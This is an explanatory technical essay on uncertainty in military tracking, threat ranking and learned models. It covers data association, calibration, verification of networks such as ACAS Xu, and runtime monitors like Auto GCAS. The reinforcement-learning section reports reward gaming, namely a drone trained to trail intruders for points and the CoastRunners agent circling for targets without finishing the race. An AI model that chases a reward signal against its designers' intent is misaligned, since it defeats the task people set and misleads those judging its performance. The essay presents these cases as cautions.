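When several aircraft are in view, the tracker must also work out which detection belongs to which track, a problem called data association. The tracker usually begins by discarding detections implausibly far from a track's predicted position. A nearest-neighbour tracker then chooses the pairings with the smallest total distance. A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps several sets of pairings until later detections make one set more likely than the others. Joint probabilistic data association, which *State Estimation* (2026) describes, updates each track with a probability-weighted sum of the plausible detections.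 If one detection is 100 metres ahead of the prediction with probability 0.7 and another is 300 metres ahead with probability 0.3, the track moves as if the radar had detected something 160 metres ahead, where there may be nothing.

Mistakes in association also affect identification. If a friendly and an enemy aircraft cross and their tracks swap, the friendly label moves to the enemy. If a track breaks and the tracker starts a new one, the new track has no label until someone identifies the aircraft again.

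Trackers can perform much worse in live trials than in simulation. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (Lydeard, Ahmad and Godsill, 2025), a study with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence, compared seven trackers on 100 simulated data sets and on radar data from six flights by small drones. A multiple-model tracker followed its targets for 98% of their flight time in simulation but only 62% in the live trials. A simple nearest-neighbour tracker reached 82% live, but it produced an average of 4.85 tracks for each drone, so an operator would have seen several drones for each real one. The two new trackers proposed in the paper fell from 99% to 86%.

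An earlier tracker from the same Cambridge group ranked last in simulation, at 85%, but first in the live trials, at 90%. The simulator used the same assumptions about motion and detections as the two new trackers, which partly explains why they did so well there. Six flights are too few to settle which tracker is best. Only the drones carried position recorders, so Lydeard and colleagues could not count false tracks in the live data. The earlier tracker had produced the most false tracks in simulation, so its live ranking may overstate its performance.

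### Checking a filter's stated uncertainty

A filter is consistent if its errors average zero and their actual spread matches P. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes the usual test. Testers divide each squared error by the variance the filter calculated for it, using a matrix version for several quantities at once, and average the results over many runs. The average should be close to the number of quantities in the state, and the chi-square distribution gives the range expected by chance. A higher average means the filter is overconfident. For a state of four quantities, an average of 23 would mean that the squared errors were nearly six times as large as the filter calculated, so a margin given as 10 metres should be about 24 metres.

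This test needs ground truth, which is often unavailable, as *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) points out. In use, engineers can run a similar test on the innovations, which requires only the measurements. In the step above, the innovation was 100 metres and its predicted variance was 12,500, so the squared innovation divided by the variance is 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8. For a consistent filter, the expected average of this ratio is 1, and its average over 100 such steps will lie between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time.

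Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026), in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, simulated a system that tracks drones by the echoes of mobile-phone signals. With one transmitter and one receiver, the system could not determine the drone's height, so the tracker had to start from an assumed one. The researchers separately tested a second transmitter and an antenna array with a vertical dimension. Over five runs each, both changes reduced the spread of the final height estimates from 12.7 metres to 0.2. The estimates were also close to the true height with the second transmitter, but they were still about 6 metres off with the new array. Estimates can therefore vary little between runs and still have a steady error, which only a comparison with the true height will reveal.

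A jammer can also easily defeat the innovation test by generating false echoes that move smoothly, as an aircraft would. The innovations will look normal, and the filter will pass the test while tracking a target that does not exist.

### Bayesian networks and threat ranking

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with a table of probabilities for each variable given its causes. In the radar example, arrows run from "hostile" to "silent" and to "descending". Adding a variable for battle damage, with arrows to the same two cues, lets the program estimate the probability of "hostile" at 16% instead of the simpler network's 61%.

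Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, tested this idea on the problem of telling a cone-shaped warhead from a cylindrical part of the missile that flies alongside it. Several radar features, such as apparent length, depend on the radar's viewing angle. A network that included this angle did better than one that treated the features as independent, and the best version was 99.9% accurate with only four features. But the data were simulated and free of noise, and the researchers used the same data to set the network's probabilities and to test it, which they warn could make the results too optimistic. They also note that networks which wrongly assume independence often outperform more complex ones. A larger network needs more probabilities, and its designers may have little data to estimate them.

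In another simulation, Maurer and colleagues had two sensors track the same three objects, and the program had to match the tracks from one sensor to those from the other. The probability of the correct matching reached 0.9 by the second measurement when the features distinguished the objects well. With features that distinguished them poorly, it rose only from 1/6 to 1/2 after twelve measurements, and an interceptor may not have time to take that many.

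To rank threats, a network combines the evidence about each track into a single probability or score, and the program sorts the tracks by it. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for the Australian defence department, groups the evidence under proximity, capability and intent. Sensors can measure proximity and much of capability. Intent is harder to judge, and clues include the aircraft's behaviour, its fire-control radar and the political climate. Hammond correctly argues that yes-or-no rules can lead to wrong outcomes because sensor data are uncertain, but with a network someone has to estimate how much a tense political climate raises the chance of an attack. The resulting table of hand-picked probabilities is easier to revise than the single hand-picked threshold it replaces, but no better founded.

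An ordinary probability also cannot distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence, since either can produce 50%. Hammond therefore prefers an evidential network, which can assign some weight to "hostile or friendly, unknown which". *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* similarly argues that evidence in combat is often sparse and that users need to know how much of an answer rests on ignorance. Hammond concedes that this approach requires more complicated mathematics. Maurer and colleagues add that the underlying theory does not specify where the initial weights should come from, and they prove that its results can be identical to those of Bayes's rule when each piece of evidence points only to single types of object.

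### Checking calibration

To check whether a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, testers collect the tracks it scored at around 61% and count how many were hostile. With 100 such tracks, the count should be 61, give or take 10. Testers can check the confidence scores of neural networks in the same way.

The result holds only for the base rate in the test. Suppose that half the aircraft in an exercise play the enemy. A program with a prior of 50% will then give every silent track a 95% chance of being hostile, and 95% of them will be. If the army uses the same program in an airspace where one track in 100 is hostile, it will still display 95%, but only 16% of those silent tracks will be hostile. This is a case of distribution shift. An engineer has to find out the new base rate, but the fix is then simple, because the prior in an explicit model is a separate number that the engineer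 can change without touching the rest.

### From a probability to an action

A Markov decision process is a standard way to choose actions when their effects are uncertain. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step. The value of a state s is:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

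r is the immediate reward for action a, the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An exact solution gives the best policy for the stated probabilities and rewards. When the true state is hidden, as an aircraft's identity is, the planner works with probabilities such as the 61%. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve.

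Suppose the harm from leaving a hostile aircraft alone is scored at 100 and the harm from shooting down a friendly one at 150. For the silent, descending track, the expected harm is about 61 for holding fire and 59 for shooting. A third option is to wait ten seconds for a visual check that will settle the aircraft's identity, with a 20% risk that a hostile aircraft gets through because of the delay. The expected harm of waiting is only about 12 (0.61 × 0.2 × 100), but a program that compared only shooting and holding fire would recommend shooting. The recommendation also depends on the harm scores, which are moral and political judgements that can't be derived mathematically.

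If there is no time to wait, these costs give a threshold for firing of 150 / (150 + 100) = 60%, and the probability that the track is hostile is just above it. But if one aircraft in 103 is hostile instead of one in 100, the probability falls to 59.8% and the program recommends holding fire. Nobody knows a wartime base rate that precisely. The probability changes smoothly with the evidence, but the recommended action changes abruptly at the threshold, so someone who can predict the probability to within a few points may still be unable to predict the action.

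Error rates are easier to forecast than single outcomes. If a crew fires on every silent, descending track and the two cues are independent, a planner can predict that out of 10,000 tracks the crew will fire on about 126, of which about 50 will be friendly, but not which 50. If battle damage links the cues, the program will still display 61%, but the crew will fire on 472 tracks, of which 396 are friendly. The program's arithmetic would contain no mistake. A calibration check on silent, descending tracks would expose the false assumption of independence, but only after someone had correctly identified enough of those aircraft.

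## Learned models: why their behaviour is hard to prove in advance

An engineer who suspects that a Bayesian network wrongly treats two cues as independent can check its diagram and add the missing arrow. Learned models also make assumptions, but these come from the training data and are encoded, without labels, in thousands or billions of parameters. Mathematicians can still prove some results about such models, mostly about average behaviour over many cases or narrow properties of a single network.

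### Fitting a model to examples

In supervised learning, engineers collect examples with the correct answers attached, such as radar tracks of known identity, and choose a formula with adjustable parameters. If speed is the only measurement, the formula might be:

P(hostile) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − b) / s))

v is the speed, b is the speed at which the probability is 50%, and s determines how gradually it rises. Training adjusts b and s to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. A common loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This is 0.11 if the model gave it 90% and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

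A neural network is a larger formula that engineers fit in the same way. Its nodes form layers, and each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using the parameters as weights. The node then passes the result through a simple function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

To estimate accuracy, engineers hold back some examples from training and test the finished model on them. If it labels 9,500 of 10,000 held-out tracks correctly, its true accuracy is probably within 0.4 percentage points of 95%. This calculation works for a network of any size and doesn't require anyone to understand the network. However, it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence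 AI*, stress that no theory predicts how well a particular model will do. Developers have to measure its performance and extrapolate.

An accuracy figure for single inputs can also overstate how reliably a system performs a whole task. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is 95% accurate on single images but needs up to 30 images to cover one item. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on an item that needs 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Images of the same item share lighting and dirt, so errors will often occur together, and more items will be error-free than this calculation suggests.

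### Deterministic, but hard to predict

A network with frozen parameters is a fixed formula, so anyone with a copy can run it on a given input to see what it does. It is hard to say anything about how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

A ReLU node is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which nodes are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, but a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. The rule-based radar with 100 tracks and three conditions per track has the same number of cases. Engineers could shrink the radar problem by checking one track at a time, but they cannot divide most networks this way because each node feeds many nodes in the next layer.

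The speed formula shows how a model can be confident far from its training data. Suppose, using invented figures, that the training tracks flew at between 100 and 350 metres a second, and training produced b = 250 and s = 20. The formula gives a track at 300 metres a second a 92% probability of being hostile. For a track at 1,000 metres a second, nearly three times as fast as any example, it gives odds of about 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1 that the track is hostile, although the object could be a false echo or a friendly missile. This confidence comes from extending the curve to speeds for which there were no training data.

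Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a curve fitted to 11 slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. The curve follows the parabola closely where the points are dense and departs from it where they are far apart. A deep network can represent much more complicated curves, so it could zigzag wildly in such a gap. It would still return a value for every input, and a user could not tell from that value alone whether any training example was nearby.

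### How the data in use can differ

The simplest form of distribution shift is a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose an image recogniser is 98.9% accurate by day and 60% accurate at dusk. If a tenth of the test images show dusk, its overall accuracy is 95%. In a campaign where four fifths of the images show dusk, its overall accuracy falls to 68%, although the network and its accuracy on each kind of image have not changed. Laboratory tests have measured drops of this kind.

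The base rate can also change, as it did in the move from an exercise with equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft to an airspace with one hostile track in 100. If nothing else has changed, an engineer can use Bayes's rule to correct a learned model's probabilities, as with an explicit model.

A change in what the inputs mean is harder to deal with. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a model that ranks sites by their resemblance to places of past hostile activity. After the developers collected the data, a civilian logistics service began to produce the same pattern. The model now gives the civilian site a high score because it matches that pattern, and only new labels from someone who knows the area can correct this.

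Kroll and Berzins go further and argue that performance in real scenarios is "necessarily lower" than estimates from laboratories and tests, because data sets are finite. This is too strong as a general law, since the recogniser in the example would do better in the field than in the test if it worked only by day. But armies can seldom choose the light they operate in, and the enemy has a reason to choose dusk, so performance is more likely to fall. Kroll and Berzins also ask whether anyone can set an upper bound on this fall, over time or across deployments. Held-out data cannot provide one, because a score under old conditions does not show how different the new ones will be.

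### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Training makes actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The result is a policy, often a network that takes in the situation and returns an action. Planning with a Markov decision process has the same goal but starts from a table of probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning can find good actions by trial and error without one.

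The policy that earns the most reward may not do what the engineers wanted. Suppose they train a drone to drive intruders away from a base. It earns 1 point for each second that it keeps the intruder in view and 20 points if the intruder leaves. The exercise ends when the intruder leaves or after 60 seconds. A drone that drives the intruder off after 10 seconds earns 30 points, while one that follows it for the full minute earns 60. Training will therefore favour following. The engineers have rewarded a different task from the one they had in mind, even though the code contains no error. Raising the bonus to 100 points would make driving the intruder off worth more than following it for the full minute, but engineers can only correct the flaws they notice.

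In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a policy does its job, so someone has to examine what the policy does. Simulated trials are also limited because a real opponent may manoeuvre in ways the simulator's designers never considered. Kroll and Berzins describe a partial remedy: restricting the region in which training may search for policies. If engineers can show that every policy in that region is safe, they do not need to know which one training will produce. This assurance still depends on how well "safe" is defined and whether the assumptions behind the limits hold.

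### How a language model writes

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its first training is much like supervised learning, with the next token in existing text as the label. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out how it generates text. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text. The usual conversion is:

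pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model is drafting a supply plan and has to complete "The convoy should take the ... road". To keep the example small, let only three words be possible: "northern" with a score of 2.0, "coastal" with 1.6 and "southern" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 55%, 37% and 8%. At 0.5, they are 68%, 31% and 1%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "northern" approaches 100%, and engineers use "temperature 0" to mean that the decoder always picks the token with the highest score.

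At a temperature of 1, two runs will choose different roads 55% of the time. The rest of each plan builds on that choice, so one may discuss mountain passes and the other coastal batteries. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only 20 tokens.

The decoder picks its tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random. An engineer who fixes the generator's starting value, the model, the full input and the computing environment will therefore get the same text each time. This helps investigators repeat a run, but it does not tell a planner what the model will write about a new situation.

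### Why outputs vary even without sampling

With the temperature at 0, the decoder no longer draws at random, yet repeated runs can still differ because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

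Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together (the batch size). Different splits can produce slightly different rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model's outputs changed significantly with the number of processors, the hardware version and the batch size, even with sampling off. The rounding differences are usually harmless, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text can then diverge. A staff officer could therefore get a different answer to the same question because more colleagues were using the server.

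Engineers can largely prevent this variation. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation at temperature 0 to calculations whose results depend on the batch, and published replacements that give the same result for any batch. Operators of language-model servers have begun adopting them. An army that runs its own servers can require these replacements, while one that rents a commercial service may not know when the model changes.

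Repeatable text can also be wrong every time. Stadelmann and colleagues cite a model's answer to a puzzle in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says that he cannot operate on his son. Asked who the surgeon is to the boy, the model replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to the well-known riddle this puzzle imitates, and the model followed the familiar pattern instead of the puzzle's actual wording. Newer models may get this puzzle right, but nobody has a list of all the other cases in which a familiar pattern leads to a wrong answer.

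### From one answer to a chain of actions

An agent uses a language model to choose actions as well as to write. Hydari and Iqbal describe a program that turns the model's text into an action, such as a database query, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next action. A different token can become a different query, which returns different information and leads to a different plan. Fixing the starting value for the random numbers does not ensure the same plan if the database has changed between runs. Researchers have measured this kind of inconsistency in military planning tasks.

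Errors can also accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. To raise that chance to 90%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. An agent whose steps still succeed 99% of the time could also reach 90% by detecting and repairing nine errors in ten, because only one step in 1,000 would then cause a lasting failure.

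The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten, but errs at 10% of steps on the tenth, which involves unfamiliar equipment. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now completes 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. Dependence between steps can also make the agent less reliable, because a wrong figure in step 3 becomes part of the input for every later step and can lead to more errors. An average success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent will finish a task.

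### Proving a property of a network

For a network small enough to write on one line, we can prove what it will do with every input. Take this network with two ReLU nodes and an input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method is to calculate the range of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are valid but too wide to prove the property, because they combine values that can't occur together. The first part is 1 only when x is 1, and the second part is then 0.5.

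Exact case analysis avoids this. If x is at most 0.5, the second node is off and the output is x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If x is larger, both nodes are on and the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is 0 to 0.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

A compromise is to divide the input range into pieces and calculate simple bounds for each. The upper bound falls from 1 to 0.75 with pieces of width 0.25, and to 0.55 with pieces of width 0.05, which proves the property. Many modern verification programs keep bounds as linear expressions in x, so that the x in one part can cancel the x in another. Where the bounds are still too wide, they split the problem into cases. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every node.

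### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The founding case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers modelled the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process and stored the solution in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

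Earlier testing had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave wrongly between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a property. It treats the numbers entering and leaving a ReLU node as separate variables and lets them be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only if it has had to repair the same node five times. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violating input exists.

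Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the networks that, in defined situations with another aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". They also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, which took 110 hours of computing in total, but ran out of time on the other four. Using Reluplex, they found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

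Another result shows that a network can violate a property without being faulty. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score under conditions similar to those with the distant, slower aircraft, but 35 networks violated it for some inputs. The developers decided that this was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn, so the mistake was in the property. Proofs about networks therefore need the same validation as proofs about rules.

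### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares verification programs on computers that cost the same to rent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each decided all 186 ACAS Xu properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47, with a limit of under two minutes per property. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

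| Network | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Advice is right in defined situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier, 138 million | Label stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label stays the same when all pixels change slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
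| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 | Label stays the same when all pixels change by up to 1/255 of their range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label stays the same when all pixels change slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Digit classifiers, 342,000 to 855,000 | Label stays the same when the digit slants | 64 | 8 | 0 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, which use the design behind most language models, have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGGNet16, but they contain more complicated functions that are harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets and left out images for which a simpler method already gave a proof, so the proportions are not typical of ordinary images. No benchmark in the competition used a network close to the size of a large language model.

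The digit result is encouraging on distribution shift, because slanting a digit is a more realistic change than altering pixels arbitrarily. But the proof relies on a second network to generate the slanted images, and it covers only the images that network can produce. To prove something similar about tanks in fog, an engineer would need a model of fog checked against real fog.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel would lead to a wrong label. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be verified for changes of up to 8/255. An army that chose the second network would get guarantees against larger changes, but that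 network mislabelled more than four in ten images even when they were unaltered.

The verifiers are also software and contain errors. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, while Agate, which is unfinished, gave 955. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but it had given ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer set leaves out images with easily found counterexamples, so false proofs there could go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

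Rounding also makes proof harder. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the limit may violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues say that their rules can make the verdict in borderline cases repeatable, but not independent of the software that runs the network.

These proofs also cover only the network. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for networks together with the systems they control. For ACAS Xu, correct advice at every moment does not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how fast they turn, what the other aircraft does and how accurate the sensors are.

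### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, but it works with a model of any size. The program returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set should contain the right label in, say, 90% of cases.

Suppose engineers have 99 tracks of known identity that they did not use in training. For each track, they subtract the probability the model gave to the correct label from 1, so a high number means a bad answer. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest, because 90 is 90% of (99 + 1). If this number is 0.85, the program will include every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model then gives a new track probabilities of 0.6 for friendly, 0.3 for hostile and 0.1 for civilian, the track gets the set "friendly or hostile".

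The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new track and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the new track's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the chance that it is among the first 90 is at least 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets. The set "friendly, hostile or civilian" is always right, but only because it includes every possibility, so it is no use to an operator.

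The 90% is also an average. If a tenth of the tracks come at dusk, the sets could contain the right label 94% of the time by day but only 54% at dusk, and still reach 90% overall. The rate can also be lower for a crew that acts only on sets with a single label. Suppose 60 tracks out of 100 get all three labels and the other 40 get a single label, which is correct for 30 of them. The sets then contain the right label 90% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time when the crew acts. If the enemy introduces a new decoy after the engineers collected their 99 tracks, the old and new tracks are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee fails, and the screen shows no warning.

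### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to provide that warning by flagging inputs that differ from the training data. A simple version flags inputs for which the model's confidence is low, but it would miss the object at 1,000 metres a second, for which confidence is highest. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example would catch that object, because no example was faster than 350 metres a second. Other detectors compare several trained models and flag inputs for which their outputs differ.

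All of them depend on dangerous inputs looking unusual in whatever the detector measures. The friendly fighter with the broken transponder and the civilian site that resembles a hostile one do not look unusual. Detectors can also miss gradual change. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a system that flags only sharp departures from the norm, so a slow shift in movement or communications may worry an experienced analyst without triggering an alert.

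False alarms limit detectors too, because ordinary inputs usually far outnumber unfamiliar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones, only about 2% of its warnings will be correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. To choose a sensible threshold, engineers need examples of the inputs the system will meet, but they have no examples of truly new ones. Some designers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks the system's behaviour against fixed limits instead of judging whether the input is familiar.

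### Whether a measured error rate can justify high-stakes use

Stadelmann and colleagues state most of the premises behind the view that learned systems are inherently unfit for high-stakes decisions, but they do not conclude that armed forces should avoid such systems. They write that "being error-free is not part of the methodology". A model's errors, they say, differ from human ones and can look absurd to a person, and its output does not reveal whether it is right. In their view, better uncertainty estimates reduce the effects of these problems but do not change the model's statistical nature. They want users to learn the basics of machine learning, train together with the system they will use and check its results independently, though they concede that such checks can become rubber-stamping under time pressure.

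Learned models warrant caution because people may not know how often the models err in the conditions at hand, or which kinds of input cause the errors. This is a better reason than their statistical nature. Radars, Kalman filters and human lookouts also err with some probability, and armies rely on all of them, so a ban for that reason would cover them too.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, imply that the tolerable error rate depends on the system's job. They ask whether a 5% error rate would be acceptable in a system that controls a lethal weapon, or in one that only makes recommendations. They would allow a system to be used once tests under varied and hostile conditions have justified confidence in it for the particular mission. They also accept that learned models are often brittle near the limits of their competence, and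 that those limits are hard to anticipate.

Relying on a learned model works well when its errors do little harm and are easy to catch. If a model sorts photographs of engine parts and a mechanic also looks at each part, a 5% error rate wastes a little time. If a model nominates 1,000 targets, the same rate means 50 wrong ones. Having the model recommend targets is not much safer than having it choose them if nobody has time to check the recommendations.

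Very low error rates are also hard to establish by measurement. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a fatal error in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent trials with no fatal errors. The trials must also resemble the conditions the system will face in use. Testers can come fairly close to those conditions for a mine-hunting vehicle in a harbour that the navy has surveyed, and the navy can keep the vehicle out of other waters. This is harder for a system that picks out fighters in a city, because the enemy partly controls its inputs, so 30,000 trials from last year may be a poor guide to its future error rate.

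## Systems that combine the families

A learned controller needs less verification if a simpler program can stop it before it does harm. In run-time assurance, also called the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller steers the vehicle, and a simple, verified backup takes over when a runtime monitor predicts that the vehicle is about to break a stated limit. The unverified controller can be a neural network or a person.

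### How a monitor overrides a controller

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write each limit as an inequality on measured quantities. If a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, the distance between them minus 30 must never be negative.

The monitor has to keep the vehicle in states from which the backup can still prevent a violation, not just check that the vehicle obeys the limit now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time.

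Suppose a drone with a top speed of 20 metres a second must not cross a boundary, and its backup can brake at 5 metres a second squared (the figures are invented). At top speed, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, it travels another 8 metres first, and if its measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must intervene when the measured distance to the boundary is 53 metres. This calculation doesn't depend on the controller, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller. If a poor controller makes the drone brake every few seconds, the drone may be safe, but it will not finish its mission.

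The guarantee holds only if the monitor's sensors are right, someone can write the limit down, and the backup can act in time. If a jammer shifts the drone's measured position by 100 metres, the drone can be 40 metres past the boundary while the monitor still calculates that it has 60 metres to go. If a tailwind weakens the braking to 4 metres a second squared, the drone needs a total of 58 metres to stop and can overshoot by up to 10 metres. The backup must also be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state. A truck can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might fly in circles.

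Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre during the mission. Advance calculation leaves little work for the onboard computer, but for complicated vehicles it often yields a set of safe states much smaller than the true one, so the backup interrupts harmless manoeuvres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that the guarantees of such checks, which need little computation, depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematics. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its forecasts get less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

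The backup does not always need to be verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the monitor accepts a new command only if it can also find a safe escape from the state the command leads to. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the last escape that passed the check. The paper proves that this keeps groups of simulated F-16 fighters from colliding, even though the neural networks flying them occasionally issued unsafe commands. The proof covers collisions in the simulated model, and a real F-16 may not turn exactly as the model does.

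### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-documented automatic override in military use. When a fighter is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

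Skoog's slides from the 2009 test programme, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, explain the calculation. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, the stores it carries and its available thrust. The system also scans a stored map of terrain heights around the expected path, divides the ground into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. This produces a single profile, in which a peak slightly to one side counts as if it were straight ahead. If the recovery path comes too close to the profile, the autopilot takes over.

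In a simplified example, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 177 metres of height every second. If the roll takes one second and the speed stays constant, the jet loses 177 metres during the roll and about 450 more during the pull-up, so the recovery must begin at least 630 metres above flat ground.

The designers ranked three rules, with preventing collisions last. The system must first do no harm, meaning it should manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. Second, it must not impede the pilot's mission. Fighter pilots routinely dive at the ground on purpose, and they might switch off a system that interfered too often, losing its protection.

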